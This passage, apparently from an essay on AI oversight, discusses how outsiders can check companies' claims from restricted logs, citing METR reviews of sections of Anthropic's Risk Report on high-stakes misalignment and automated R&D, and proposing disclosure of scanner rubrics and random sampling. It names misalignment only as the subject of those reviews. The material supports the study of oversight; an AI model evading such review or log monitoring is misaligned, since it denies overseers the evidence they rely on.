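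Companies have good reasons to restrict some logs, which can contain private conversations, working attacks and trade secrets. But outsiders must then rely on the company's own account of what the logs show. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's internal report for METR.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they judged Anthropic's account of its evidence. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but the reviewers say it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

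The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the following month. Anthropic gave METR the private report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. Readers therefore know where the public argument is incomplete.

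An analyst who reports a pattern from a restricted log can make the same kind of disclosure by publishing the scanner's rubric, the counts in each group and the number of questions asked, without releasing any transcripts. An outside reviewer with access can then draw a random sample, label it and run the stated test. If the company chooses the sample instead, the reviewer can confirm that the incidents in it are real but cannot check how common they are.
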